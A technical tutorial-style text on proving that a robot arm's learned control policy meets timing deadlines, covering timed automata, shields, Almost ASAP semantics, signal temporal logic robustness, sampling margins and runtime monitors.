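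This procedure might never end. If a loop in the model never resets some clock, such as one that counts the arm's total working time, each round produces a new zone with larger numbers. Tools therefore enlarge zones by replacing limits above the largest relevant number with "no limit". This step, called extrapolation, makes the number of possible zones finite.

Extrapolation gives correct answers if all guards compare single clocks with fixed numbers, but guards on the difference between two clocks can lead to wrong ones. Bouyer and colleagues present an automaton for which every extrapolation to finitely many zones reports that an unreachable location is reachable. The mistake can only be a false alarm, because enlarging a zone never removes real behaviour. TChecker, a newer open-source tool, avoids the problem by leaving the zones unchanged. It skips a new zone if an earlier one can match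 every step possible from the new one.

Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Much of the difficulty comes from combining components. Ten components with five locations each have almost ten million combinations of locations, even without counting clock values. Still, Srivathsan (2022) notes in *Reachability in timed automata* that three decades of research have produced industrial-strength tools.

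The observer must be simple so that an algorithm can always complete the check. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether one timed automaton allows every behaviour of another. The problem becomes solvable if the specification is deterministic, meaning that the events and their times determine its next step. A rule about one entry and one stop easily satisfies this condition.

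### When a model meets its deadline because time stops

A tool can also report that Error is unreachable because a careless model of the deadline excludes the runs in which the real system would miss it. Alur and Dill point out that, under their definition of correctness, even an implementation with no behaviour satisfies every specification.

Suppose an engineer adds the invariant x ≤ 300 to all three locations of the arm's model to express that the arm stops in time. If a person enters at the moment of an observation, just too late to appear in the picture, x is already 300 when the next observation comes. The policy needs at least 80 ms more, but the run is stuck because the invariant does not allow any time to pass and no edge is available. The tool reports that the arm always meets its deadline, but only because the invariant assumes that x never exceeds 300.

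A state from which time can't continue is called a timelock. A search for deadlocks, states from which no further event is possible, would find this one. The search would miss it if the Computing location also had a loop that wrote a log entry and took no time, because the model could then write log entries forever while x stayed at 300.

A run with infinitely many events in a finite time is a Zeno run. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) traces the term to Abadi and Lamport, who named it after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea and his paradoxes. Time can pass between the events, as long as the intervals shrink fast enough. In Alur and Dill's example, events happen at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and time never reaches 1.

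Alur and Dill exclude Zeno runs by definition, but a plain reachability search doesn't check for them. One of Bengtsson and Yi's methods for checking deadlines therefore requires that the model contain no Zeno loops that stop time. Checking for these loops can take a lot of computation. According to *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011), deciding whether a timed automaton has any run in which time continues forever is also PSPACE-complete.

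Zeno runs are impossible if every loop resets some clock and also requires that clock to reach a fixed positive value, because each round then takes at least that long. Checking this simple sufficient condition is often enough. The policy's observation cycle meets it because each round takes 300 ms, but the log-entry loop does not.

### Timed games and shields

Timed automata can also help an engineer work out what a controller has to do. In a timed game, the controller controls some edges and its environment controls the rest. *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) defines a game with one automaton per player, in which one player's moves are all controllable and the other's are all uncontrollable. The controller wins if it can avoid Error whatever the environment does.

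The program solves the robot arm's game by working backwards from Error. Braking takes 200 ms and the arm must be at rest when x reaches 300, so a controller that hasn't begun to brake by x = 100 has lost. Until then, the controller may do anything that doesn't lengthen the braking time.

A shield can enforce this solution on a learned policy. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a shield as a component that monitors a system's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when a violation is imminent. For the arm, the shield would let the policy's commands through until x = 100 and then apply the brakes. Other enforcement methods buffer events until the whole sequence is acceptable. Buffering is of little use for a moving arm because waiting adds to the reaction time. The paper also describes enforcers built from timed automata as often inadequate for systems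 that must respond continuously to their surroundings.

UPPAAL Tiga, a version of UPPAAL for timed games, can compute shields automatically. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) extends this to systems with randomness and continuously changing quantities such as speed, including those whose controllers act at irregular intervals. The tool also converts the shield into a smaller decision tree that makes exactly the same decisions, and passes it to UPPAAL Stratego, where a policy can learn by trial and error with the shield in place. *About Time* (2025) adds timing to the reward in reinforcement learning using "timed reward machines", which can encourage a policy to act on time but, unlike a shield, can't prevent a late action.

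A shield for the arm would do nearly all the emergency stopping, because the policy commands a stop within 100 ms only if a person enters no more than 20 ms before an observation. If people enter at random moments, that happens for at most one entry in fifteen. The guarantee therefore depends on the shield and on the sensor that detects entries. If the sensor takes 30 ms to signal an entry, the shield must brake within 70 ms of the signal. The game as described has no such delay, but *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) covers timed games under delayed control.

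## Does a timed proof still hold when the controller needs time to react?

The shield for the robot arm lets the policy's commands through until 100 ms after a person enters and then applies the brakes. In the model, braking begins at exactly that moment. A real program detects the entry slightly late and takes a little longer to send the brake command, so the arm stops after the 300 ms have passed. The proof is correct for the model but does not apply to this machine.

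Computer scientists call the assumption behind such models the synchrony hypothesis: a program responds to its inputs instantly. The usual justification is that computers are so much faster than the machines they control that their reaction time hardly matters. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin (2004), in *Almost ASAP Semantics*, accept this assumption for designing a controller but argue that engineers should check it formally before they trust the result. The semantics of timed automata, meaning the rules that determine which runs an automaton has, contains three idealisations:

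- The controller acts at the exact moment the model requires.
- The controller notices an event at the moment it happens.
- Clocks measure time with perfect precision, whereas a computer's clock advances in ticks.

### Controllers that no computer can run

Some controllers pass verification although no hardware could run them, and excluding Zeno runs is not enough to prevent this. De Wulf and colleagues mention simple timed automata that have to act at times 0, 1/2, 1, 1¼, 2, 2⅛, 3, 3 1/16 and so on. This is not a Zeno run, because time passes every whole number, but the pause after each whole number is half as long as the pause after the previous one. If the unit is a second, the controller has less than a nanosecond between two actions after half a minute.

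An engineer can account for the controller's reaction time by adding the processor, its clock and its delays to the model as further automata. This is accurate, but it makes the model large and requires the engineer to know the hardware in advance. De Wulf and colleagues instead keep the idealised design and loosen its timing during verification.

### Allowing a delay of Δ

In the usual reading of a controller model, the controller takes every action as soon as possible, or ASAP. The "Almost ASAP" semantics adds a tolerance, Δ, which is unrelated to the control step Δt. It changes the controller's behaviour in three ways:

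- An action becomes urgent only after it has been possible for a time Δ. Until then the controller may act or wait.
- The controller may notice an event up to Δ after it happens.
- Every guard widens by Δ at both ends. With Δ = 5 ms, the guard 80 ≤ y ≤ 100 becomes 75 ≤ y ≤ 105.

The wider guards allow for imprecise clocks, which can make a controller act too early as well as too late. A proof under this semantics has to cover every combination of these delays and errors.

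De Wulf and colleagues show how to translate the loosened controller back into an ordinary timed automaton, which a tool such as UPPAAL can check for any fixed Δ. Another model checker, HyTech, can treat Δ as an unknown and calculate which values are safe, but its search may never finish.

They also prove that a controller that is safe with one value of Δ is safe with every smaller value, a theorem they summarise as "faster is better". This holds because Δ is only an upper limit on delays and errors. Every run possible with a small Δ is also possible with a larger one, so the proof for the larger Δ covers it.

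### What the hardware has to guarantee

To connect Δ with a real computer, De Wulf and colleagues consider a very simple program that repeats one loop. It reads the time, checks the sensors for new events, works out which guards hold, takes at most one of the possible transitions and starts again. The hardware has to guarantee only that each loop takes at most Δ_L and that the clock ticks every Δ_P. The program then stays within the behaviour that the proof covers if

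Δ > 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P

The proof shows where these terms come from:

- The program widens its own guards by Δ_L + 2Δ_P, so that a guard that holds only briefly can't fall between two checks.
- When the program resets a clock, it records the last tick before the loop began, although the reset happens at some point during the loop. This adds up to Δ_L + Δ_P.
- Rounding the current time down to a tick adds up to Δ_P.
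- The program may act up to Δ_L after it has read the time.

A controller that is safe for some positive Δ, however small, can therefore run safely on a computer with a fast enough loop and a fine enough clock.

### One controller with no slack and one with a quarter of a second

De Wulf and colleagues illustrate this with a controller and a machine that exchange three signals. The controller sends a request, A. The machine answers with B no later than one second after the previous cycle ended. The controller then ends the cycle with C, which the machine accepts only if at least 0.5 seconds have passed since A. The machine fails if it waits more than α seconds for the next A. To leave a margin, the controller sends C 0.75 seconds after A, then immediately sends the next A.

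Under the idealised semantics, the controller is safe for both α = 1 and α = 2. But with α = 1, B may arrive one second after A, and the controller must then send C and the next A at that same instant. HyTech therefore verifies the α = 1 controller only for Δ = 0, so the proof does not carry over to any real hardware.

With α = 2, the controller has one second to spare. It may take up to Δ for each of three steps (noticing B, sending C and sending A), which would allow a Δ of a third of a second. The stricter limit comes from acting too early, because the widened guard lets the controller send C as early as 0.75 − Δ seconds, but the machine does not accept C before 0.5 seconds. Δ can therefore be at most 0.25 seconds, a limit confirmed with HyTech, so 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P must stay below 250 ms.

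The condition assumes that the clock runs at exactly the right rate. The journal version of *Almost ASAP Semantics* also covers a clock that runs too fast or too slow by a fraction ε. With M for the longest time that the controller measures, the condition becomes

Δ > (2εM + (3 + ε)Δ_L + (4 + 2ε)Δ_P) / (1 − ε)

The table applies both conditions to three loop times, with a clock that ticks every millisecond and M = 750 ms. De Wulf and colleagues give the 6 ms loop time for a Lego Mindstorms controller.

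| Loop time Δ_L | Required Δ, exact clock | Required Δ, clock off by up to 1% | Below 250 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 22 ms | 37 ms | Yes |
| 80 ms | 244 ms | 262 ms | Only with the exact clock |
| 343 ms | 1,033 ms | 1,062 ms | No |

The toy computer passes easily. An 80 ms loop, which is fast for a large neural policy, leaves a margin of 6 ms, and a 1% clock error exceeds that margin.

### A loop that fails the condition and still brakes in time

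The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be safe. For example, suppose the robot arm's shield brakes as soon as it detects an entry, and its sensor signals the entry without delay. The shield needs up to Δ to detect the entry and up to Δ to send the brake command. Both must happen within 100 ms, so Δ can be at most 50 ms.

We can also count the simple program's delay directly. If a person enters just after the program checks its sensors, the program responds in the next loop and sends the brake command in the loop after that. The command is therefore sent at most three loops after the entry.

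| Loop time | 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P with a 1 ms tick | Below 50 ms? | Longest time to the brake command | Within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 19 ms | Yes | 15 ms | Yes |
| 20 ms | 64 ms | No | 60 ms | Yes |
| 100 ms | 304 ms | No | 300 ms | No |

The 20 ms loop fails the general condition but always brakes in time. The condition includes allowances for clock errors, which don't matter here because this shield doesn't measure time.

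The same kind of count shows that the 343 ms loop in the earlier example really is too slow. The program can take up to four loops, or 1.37 seconds, from the arrival of B to the next A, and only one second is available.

### Small errors that add up

A single delay of a few milliseconds may be harmless, but timing errors can accumulate when a system repeats the same cycle. *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two clocks, x and y, and two locations. The automaton leaves the first location when x is at most 2 and resets x. It leaves the second when y is at least 2 and resets y. If it starts with x = 1 and y = 0, y is never more than 1 on arrival in the second location, so an error that requires y to be at least 2 on arrival can't happen.

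If both guards widen by Δ, the automaton can leave the first location slightly late and the second slightly early. The largest possible value of y on arrival then grows by 2Δ in every round. If time is measured in seconds and Δ is 1 ms, y can reach 2 after about 500 rounds, or roughly 17 minutes. A smaller Δ only postpones the error. But if the error requires y to be at least 3, the automaton is safe for every Δ below one third, because the accumulated timing deviations never take y much beyond 2.

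Anuj Puri had studied the same problem in the late 1990s for clocks that drift, running slightly too fast or too slow. His algorithm calculates which states an automaton can reach however small the drift is. *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* proves that the automaton can reach exactly the same states when its guards are widened by an arbitrarily small amount, with or without drift. It also corrects one of Puri's lemmas and fills in several incomplete proofs.

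An algorithm can therefore decide whether some positive Δ keeps an automaton safe. The proof assumes that every cycle resets every clock. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary reachability, but the published algorithm builds all the regions and is not usable in practice. The method may also reject a controller that would work, because it widens the environment's guards along with the controller's.

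Bouyer, Markey and Reynier, in *Robust Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Timed Automata*, extend the approach from avoiding bad states to rules about the order of events over a whole run. More recently, *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) studies how to build robust controllers when some guards require an action at an exact moment.

### When a faster computer misses the deadline

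"Faster is better" holds because a proof for Δ covers every delay from zero to Δ. Testing a system only at its longest computation times does not cover the shorter ones. *Model-Based Implementation of Real-Time Applications* (Abdellatif, Combaz and Sifakis, 2010) describes a program that first runs a task that takes K time units. If that task finishes by time 50, the program may start a long task that takes 2K. Between times 50 and 60, it may start a short task that takes K. Either task must end by time 120.

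On a computer with K = 55, the first task ends at 55, when only the short task is allowed, and the program finishes at 110. On a faster computer with K = 45, the first task ends at 45 and the program may start the long task, which ends at 135. The faster computer misses a deadline that the slower one meets. The program is safe again when K is 40 or less.

Engineers call this a timing anomaly, and it also occurs when several programs share a processor. *Eliminating Timing Anomalies in Scheduling Periodic Segmented Self-Suspending Tasks with Release Jitter* (2024) notes that a set of tasks that meets every deadline at its worst-case times can still miss one in operation because some task finished early. Abdellatif and colleagues prove that the anomaly can't occur if the model fixes the exact time of every action. One way to do this is logical execution time, in which a program reads its inputs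 at a fixed moment and releases its output at a later fixed moment, even if the result is ready sooner.

### A policy trained at one delay

A neural policy that has learned to compensate for a delay can also do worse when the delay shrinks. Suppose an arm must grasp an object moving at 0.5 m/s, and its policy was trained with a constant delay of 100 ms. The policy has learned to aim 5 cm ahead of where the camera shows the object. If the command takes effect after only 20 ms, the object has moved 1 cm and the gripper is 4 cm too far ahead.

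Training on a range of delays doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained policies on delays of 0 to 20 steps and warns that their performance may change significantly when the mix of delays changes, even if every delay remains within that range.

The theorem still holds, and it would apply to a neural policy too if somebody had proved the policy safe for every delay up to Δ. Training at one delay doesn't prove this, and mathematical results about learned policies often cover only one delay as well. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward a policy loses under an inference delay, but assumes the delay is constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) combines a learned policy with a Smith predictor, a classical method that uses a model of the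 machine to compensate for a known delay. If the real delay differs from the assumed one, the compensation is incomplete, and the engineer has to check whether the remaining feedback makes the machine unstable.

The simplest repair is to make early results wait, as in logical execution time. *DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this on a real robot by setting the delay slightly above the measured latency and applying each new plan only after that many control steps. The policy then always runs with a delay it was trained for. Waiting makes the average reaction slower but leaves the longest one unchanged if the chosen delay equals the worst case. It doesn't help when a computation takes longer than the chosen delay, which can still happen when the delay is based on measured latency.

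### If nobody can bound the policy's loop time

Δ_L has to be an upper bound. Without one, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the system's safety needs a separate argument.

One option is to apply the bound Δ_L only to the small program that receives the policy's answer and can override it, as with the fallback component described earlier. The answer can then be modelled as an event that may arrive at any time or never.

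Abdellatif and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their execution engine compares the real time with the next deadline in the model and stops the program if the deadline has passed. A robot arm needs another 200 ms to brake, so its override has to begin before the deadline.

This method can repair the shield from the beginning of this section. With a 5 ms loop and an accurate clock that ticks every millisecond, the condition requires a Δ above 19 ms, so 20 ms is enough. The shield may take up to 20 ms to notice the person and up to another 20 ms to act after its waiting time ends. That leaves 60 ms of the 100 ms for the waiting time, during which the shield can still let the policy's commands through. The arm then stops within 300 ms however long the policy takes to compute, as long as the sensor signals the entry at once and the policy can't lengthen the braking time.

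## What does signal temporal logic say about deadlines, and what does sampling hide?

A timed automaton works with events such as "a person enters" or "the arm is at rest". But an arm's sensors record numbers, so somebody has to decide which speeds count as "at rest". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about such recordings. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced it so that a program could check whether a signal has the properties its designer wants.

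### The arm's rule as a formula

A signal has a value at every moment, such as the arm's speed v at time t. STL formulas consist of a few parts:

- A predicate states that some function of the signal is at least zero. "The speed is at most 0.05 m/s" becomes 0.05 − v ≥ 0.
- "Not" and "and" have their usual meanings, and "or" and "implies" follow from them.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, read "φ until ψ", is true at time t if ψ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment.

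Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. F[a,b] φ, "eventually φ", means that φ is true at some moment in the window. G[a,b] φ, "always φ", means that φ is true throughout it. With times in seconds, the rule for the robot arm is

G (entry → F[0, 0.3] stop)

At every moment, if a person enters, the arm must stop at some point in the next 0.3 seconds.

A requirement to stop needs a speed threshold above zero. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) point out in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that a signal that decays like e^(−t) approaches zero but never reaches it, so "eventually at most zero" is false for that signal. In this section, the arm counts as stopped when its speed is 0.05 m/s or less.

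A program checking the formula will also accept an arm that pauses for an instant and then carries on. In a later overview, Maler and Nickovic avoid this problem with an example in which a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. The equivalent for the arm is G (entry → F[0, 0.3] G[0, 2] stop), which requires it to remain stopped for two seconds.

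Signal temporal logic takes its time windows from metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans proposed in 1990 for rules about facts that are either true or false. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is the part of MTL that excludes windows of a single instant, such as "exactly 300 ms later". Maler and Nickovic added predicates over numbers to the MITL formulas with bounded windows.

STL and timed automata overlap, because an algorithm can translate every MITL formula into an equivalent timed automaton. But proving that a system satisfies a formula requires a model of the whole system, and a large neural policy is hard to model. Engineers can still check recorded runs against the formula, although each pass is evidence only about that run.

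### How much room does a run have left?

Two runs can satisfy the same rule by different margins. Space robustness measures how far a signal's values can shift before the formula's truth changes. For a predicate, it is the value of the predicate's function, here 0.05 − v. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they cover, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. If the result is zero, the run may or may not satisfy the formula.

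Fainekos and Pappas prove that any signal that stays closer to the recorded one than the magnitude of its robustness estimate gets the same verdict. The true tolerance can be larger. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The calculation considers each interval separately and gives 1, although the signal could move almost 2 in either direction without changing the verdict.

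Time robustness measures how far the timing can shift. For a predicate at time t, the left version counts how long the predicate keeps its truth value after t, and the right version counts how long it has already held that value. Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false, and larger formulas combine them by the same rules as before. On a time line, left means that events can move earlier, and right means that they can move later. Papers don't use these names consistently. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues called the forward-looking version "right" in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021), but their later papers call it "left".

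The table applies all three measures to an invented run of the arm, sampled every 50 ms. The arm has been moving for one second when the person enters at time 0. It begins to brake at 50 ms, is at rest by 250 ms and moves again by 400 ms.

| Time after entry | Speed | 0.05 − v | Left time robustness of "stop" | Right time robustness of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.00 m/s | −0.95 | −200 ms | −1,000 ms |
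| 50 ms | 1.00 m/s | −0.95 | −150 ms | −1,050 ms |
| 100 ms | 0.75 m/s | −0.70 | −100 ms | −1,100 ms |
| 150 ms | 0.50 m/s | −0.45 | −50 ms | −1,150 ms |
| 200 ms | 0.25 m/s | −0.20 | 0 ms | −1,200 ms |
| 250 ms | 0 m/s | 0.05 | 100 ms | 0 ms |
| 300 ms | 0 m/s | 0.05 | 50 ms | 50 ms |

At the moment of entry, F[0, 0.3] stop takes the largest value in each column. Its space robustness is 0.05 m/s, its left time robustness 100 ms and its right time robustness 50 ms. If the stop came 50 ms later, the arm would be at rest exactly at the deadline. The 100 ms figure is cautious because an even earlier stop would also satisfy the formula. The calculation doesn't count earlier stops because it requires stop to still hold at one fixed moment, here 250 ms.

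The space robustness would still be 0.05 m/s if the arm had stopped at 200 ms or at 300 ms. A policy trained with this number as its reward therefore isn't rewarded for leaving a margin before the deadline. Time robustness differs between these runs, but it is neither continuous nor smooth, so the gradient methods that train neural networks can't optimise it directly. Rodionova and colleagues instead compute control sequences by mixed-integer linear programming, which searches over both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities.

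A rule may also involve several predicates whose timing errors differ. If a camera's time stamps lag its images, for example, an entry looks later than it was and the arm's reaction looks faster. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, which move all predicates by the same amount, from asynchronous shifts, which move each one separately. The tolerance for asynchronous shifts is never larger than the tolerance for synchronous ones.

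Left and right temporal robustness each cover time shifts in only one direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both are 2 steps, but the formula becomes false when one predicate moves 1 step earlier and another moves 2 steps later. The paper's combined measure is 1 step for this example, so the formula stays true if each predicate moves by at most 1 step, in any mix of directions.

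For rules about single events, the calculation is simpler. Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, work with lists of time-stamped events. If a response is due within T of a request, its margin is the request time plus T minus the response time. The arm's margin is 0 + 300 − 250 = 50 ms. They prove that shifting the time stamps changes the margin by no more than the sum of the shifts. If the recorded entry and stop times are each wrong by up to 20 ms, the margin changes by at most 40 ms, so the arm still met its deadline.

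Silvetti and colleagues also varied the timing of events in two case studies, on drone surveillance and a smart hospital, and found that runs with larger margins tended to tolerate more timing noise. Neither case study tested a learned policy, but the margin depends only on the event times, so an engineer could calculate it in the same way from a neural policy's log.

### Why 50 ms of time robustness is not 50 ms of permitted delay

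Time robustness describes shifts of an existing signal, which is what happens when a machine carries out a fixed plan late. Rodionova and colleagues (2023) planned a path for a simulated vehicle that had to visit one zone between steps 10 and 14 and another between steps 19 and 23. The best plan had a combined time robustness of 4 steps, so the vehicle could start up to 4 steps early or late and still satisfy the rule. A plan that maximised only left robustness tolerated a start 10 steps early but had no guaranteed tolerance for a late one.

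A feedback controller is different, because a delay changes its commands as well as when they take effect. Suppose an arm is 10 cm from its target and must come within 1 cm in one second, then stay that close for two seconds. Its controller sets the speed to five times the remaining distance per second. Without delay, the distance shrinks as 10e^(−5t) cm and reaches 1 cm after 0.46 seconds, so the right time robustness is 0.54 seconds.

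Now suppose the controller uses positions that are 400 ms old. For the first 400 ms it still reads a distance of 10 cm and moves at 50 cm/s, so it passes the target after 200 ms. It overshoots by 15 cm, then swings back to 21 cm on the other side, and the swings keep growing. In this loop, the swings grow at any delay above 314 ms (π/2 divided by the factor of 5). The controller breaks the rule at a delay well below the 540 ms of time robustness.

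Even for the emergency stop, a 50 ms delay is safe only if the arm does not speed up in the meantime. If the arm in the table held its speed for the extra 50 ms and then braked, it would slow to 0.05 m/s at 290 ms. If it instead accelerated at 2 m/s² under its old plan during those 50 ms, it would start braking from 1.1 m/s and reach the threshold at 310 ms. To find out how much delay a controller tolerates, an engineer has to simulate or analyse the control loop with the delay included.

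### What can happen between two samples?

The definitions so far use continuous time, in which "always" covers every instant, but a computer has only samples. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) defines the sampled version of STL so that each time window contains only the samples whose times fall inside it. The windows are still measured in seconds, whereas a rule that counts steps covers a different length of time if the control frequency changes.

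A time window may contain no samples. Fainekos and Pappas (2007) note in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* that "always p between times 1 and 2" is then true for every signal. "Eventually p" in the same empty window is false for every signal.

Violations can also occur between samples that satisfy the rule. Suppose the arm's gripper must always stay at least 30 cm from a person's hand, and the distance between them changes by at most 2.6 m/s. Two samples 100 ms apart both show 35 cm. In between, the hand and gripper could approach each other at that speed for 50 ms and then separate equally fast. The distance would fall to 22 cm and stay below 30 cm for about 62 ms, but both samples would still satisfy the rule. A simulator that checks for collisions only at its own time steps can miss crashes in the same way.

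Requiring a margin at every sample rules out violations between samples. Let m(t) be the amount by which the signal satisfies the predicate, here the distance minus 30 cm. Let L be the fastest rate at which m can change, and let Δt be the sampling step. Every moment between two samples is at most Δt/2 from the nearer one, so m can differ from its value at that sample by at most LΔt/2. If m is at least LΔt/2 at every sample, it is never negative in between.

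This margin is the smallest that works in general, because a signal that falls at rate L for half a step and then rises at rate L drops by the full margin between samples. A program that has both neighbouring samples, with margins a and b, can be more precise, because the lowest value m can reach between them is (a + b − LΔt)/2. In the example this is (5 + 5 − 26)/2 = −8 cm, which corresponds to the 22 cm found above.

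A monitor that runs while the arm moves does not yet have the next sample. It must use the latest one for a whole step, so it needs a margin of LΔt.

| Sampling step | Margin for a finished recording, LΔt/2 | Margin for a running monitor, LΔt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2.6 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 100 ms | 13 cm | 26 cm |
| 300 ms | 39 cm | 78 cm |

The last row applies if the only distance measurements are the neural policy's own observations, which are 300 ms apart. If the steps vary, Δt has to be the longest one. A single 120 ms gap in a recording with 20 ms steps requires six times the usual margin around that gap. L comes from the speed limits of the arm and the person, so the argument works for any policy as long as those limits hold.

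Fainekos and Pappas extend this idea to whole formulas, including those with one time window inside another. Their theorem guarantees that the formula holds at every moment up to a full step before or after a sample, so it requires the space robustness of the sampled signal to exceed LΔt. The program must also check a stricter formula, in which each "eventually" window is shortened, and each "always" window lengthened, by Δt at both ends. Finally, the sampling step must be less than a third of the shortest window in the original formula, so that no window is empty.

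In one example, the signal is sin t + sin 2t, which changes by at most 3 per unit of time. The rule requires that whenever the signal is at least 1.5, it falls to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. With a sampling step of 0.2, the signal can change by at most 0.6 between samples, so that is the required margin. The robustness calculated from the samples is 0.7428, which exceeds the margin, so the continuous signal also satisfies the rule.

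The theorem is less helpful for the arm's stop. If the arm's speed can change by 5 m/s in a second, a 20 ms step requires a margin of 0.1 m/s, but an arm at rest has a margin of only 0.05 m/s. The condition could hold only with steps shorter than 10 ms. A direct argument needs no such margin, because one sample that shows the arm at rest proves that it stopped. Only the time of entry is uncertain, by up to one step, so if the arm is at rest within 280 ms of the first sample that shows the person, it has met the 300 ms deadline. This argument does not cover a hand that enters and leaves between two samples.

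Sampling can therefore hide a violation of "always", but for "eventually" it can only hide a success. The arm's rule nests one of these operators inside the other. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) studies how much sampled sequences reveal about continuous signals, but its main results cover only formulas without such nesting.

### From the model to the machine

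Engineers often check a formula on a model and then build a machine that behaves slightly differently. In *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014) measure the distance between the two systems' outputs and rewrite the model's formula into a weaker one that the machine still satisfies.

The distance has a time part, τ, and a value part, ε. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment in either trace, the other has a moment at most τ away at which the values differ by at most ε. Suppose the real arm behaves like the one in the model but does everything 40 ms later. While both are braking, their speeds at the same moment differ by 0.2 m/s. But with τ = 40 ms, every speed has an exact match in the other trace, so ε can be zero.

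For simple formulas, the weaker version follows directly from this definition:

- Thresholds loosen by ε, so "at most 0.05 m/s" becomes "at most 0.05 + ε".
- A deadline moves back by τ. If the model stops within 300 ms of a given moment, the machine stops within 340 ms of it.
- A period during which something must stay true shrinks by τ at each end. Two seconds at rest become 1.92 seconds.

If the entry time may also differ between the traces by up to τ, the deadline moves by 2τ, to 380 ms. To guarantee 300 ms on the machine, the engineer has to prove 260 ms for the model, or 220 ms if the entry times may differ.

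Unlike time robustness, this method can account for feedback, because the machine's trace already includes the effect of its delays on the motion. But it requires estimates of τ and ε. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat this as a search for an input on which the two systems differ by more than the tolerance. The search can miss such an input, so the transferred deadline is only as reliable as the estimates of τ and ε.

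Learned policies may make that estimate fragile. An arm can often pass an obstacle on either side, and a camera image that is 40 ms older may change which side the policy chooses. The real arm then follows a different path from the one in the model, and a small shift in time cannot align the two. An ε large enough to cover both paths would make the transferred formula too weak to be useful.

### When does a monitor know that the rule is broken?

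An online monitor evaluates a formula while the machine is running. Fainekos and Pappas describe one that rewrites the formula at each sample. If a person has just entered and the arm is still moving, "stop within 300 ms" becomes "stop within 280 ms" at the next sample, 20 ms later. The monitor continues until the arm stops or no time is left.

The wait before a formula can be evaluated depends on its length, which Lindemann and Dimarogonas define as the amount of future signal sufficient to evaluate it. A predicate has length zero, and each time window adds its upper bound. "Stop within 300 ms" has length 300 ms, and "stop within 300 ms and stay stopped for two seconds" has length 2.3 seconds.

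A verdict can come sooner than that. For "eventually", the monitor can report success as soon as the arm stops, but failure only when the window closes. For "always", it can report failure immediately, but success only when the window closes. The monitor therefore reports a missed deadline only when it happens, by which time the person may already be within reach of a moving arm.

The outcome is usually settled well before then. As in the timed game, if the arm hasn't begun to brake 100 ms after the entry, it can no longer meet the deadline. A monitor that only evaluates the formula on past samples can't report the violation until the remaining 200 ms have passed.

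A predictive monitor adds a model of how the run can continue. It can raise an alarm once every possible continuation breaks the rule or, more usefully, shortly before that point. For the arm, the time left to begin braking is 300 ms minus the time since entry minus v/b, where v is the current speed and b is the deceleration. If the monitor checks every 20 ms and the brakes take 15 ms to respond, it has to raise the alarm when less than 35 ms is left, because the next check could be too late.

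Policies that output action chunks make some of this prediction easier, because the next few commands are already known. Given the time of the next observation, a monitor can calculate at the moment of entry whether the policy itself could stop the arm in time. The policy in the running example rarely can, so the monitor could trigger the brakes immediately.

The prediction's accuracy depends on the monitor's model of braking. The monitor will halt the arm unnecessarily if the model underestimates the brakes, and raise the alarm too late if it overestimates them. For example, if a heavy load lengthens braking from 200 to 240 ms and the monitor still uses 200 ms, it would raise its alarm 65 to 85 ms after the entry, and the arm would come to rest 20 to 40 ms after the deadline.

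## How is a neural controller proved safe when it acts only at intervals?

A monitor checks one run at a time. A proof that covers every run also needs a model of how the machine moves between its controller's decisions. Timed automata are too simple for this because their only continuous quantities are clocks. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic adds differential equations, so a proof can include position and speed as well as time.

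### A loop with a clock

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately simple car. It moves along a line, and its position p must stay above zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly, and a negative v moves the car towards zero. The model is a short program that repeats two steps:

- Control: choose any v for which p + Tv > 0, and set a clock t to zero.
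- Motion: let p change at rate v and t at rate 1 for any length of time, as long as t ≤ T.

The condition t ≤ T forces a new decision at least every T seconds. In the notation of the logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. The safety claim is therefore

T > 0 and p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0

where the star means that the loop may run any number of times.

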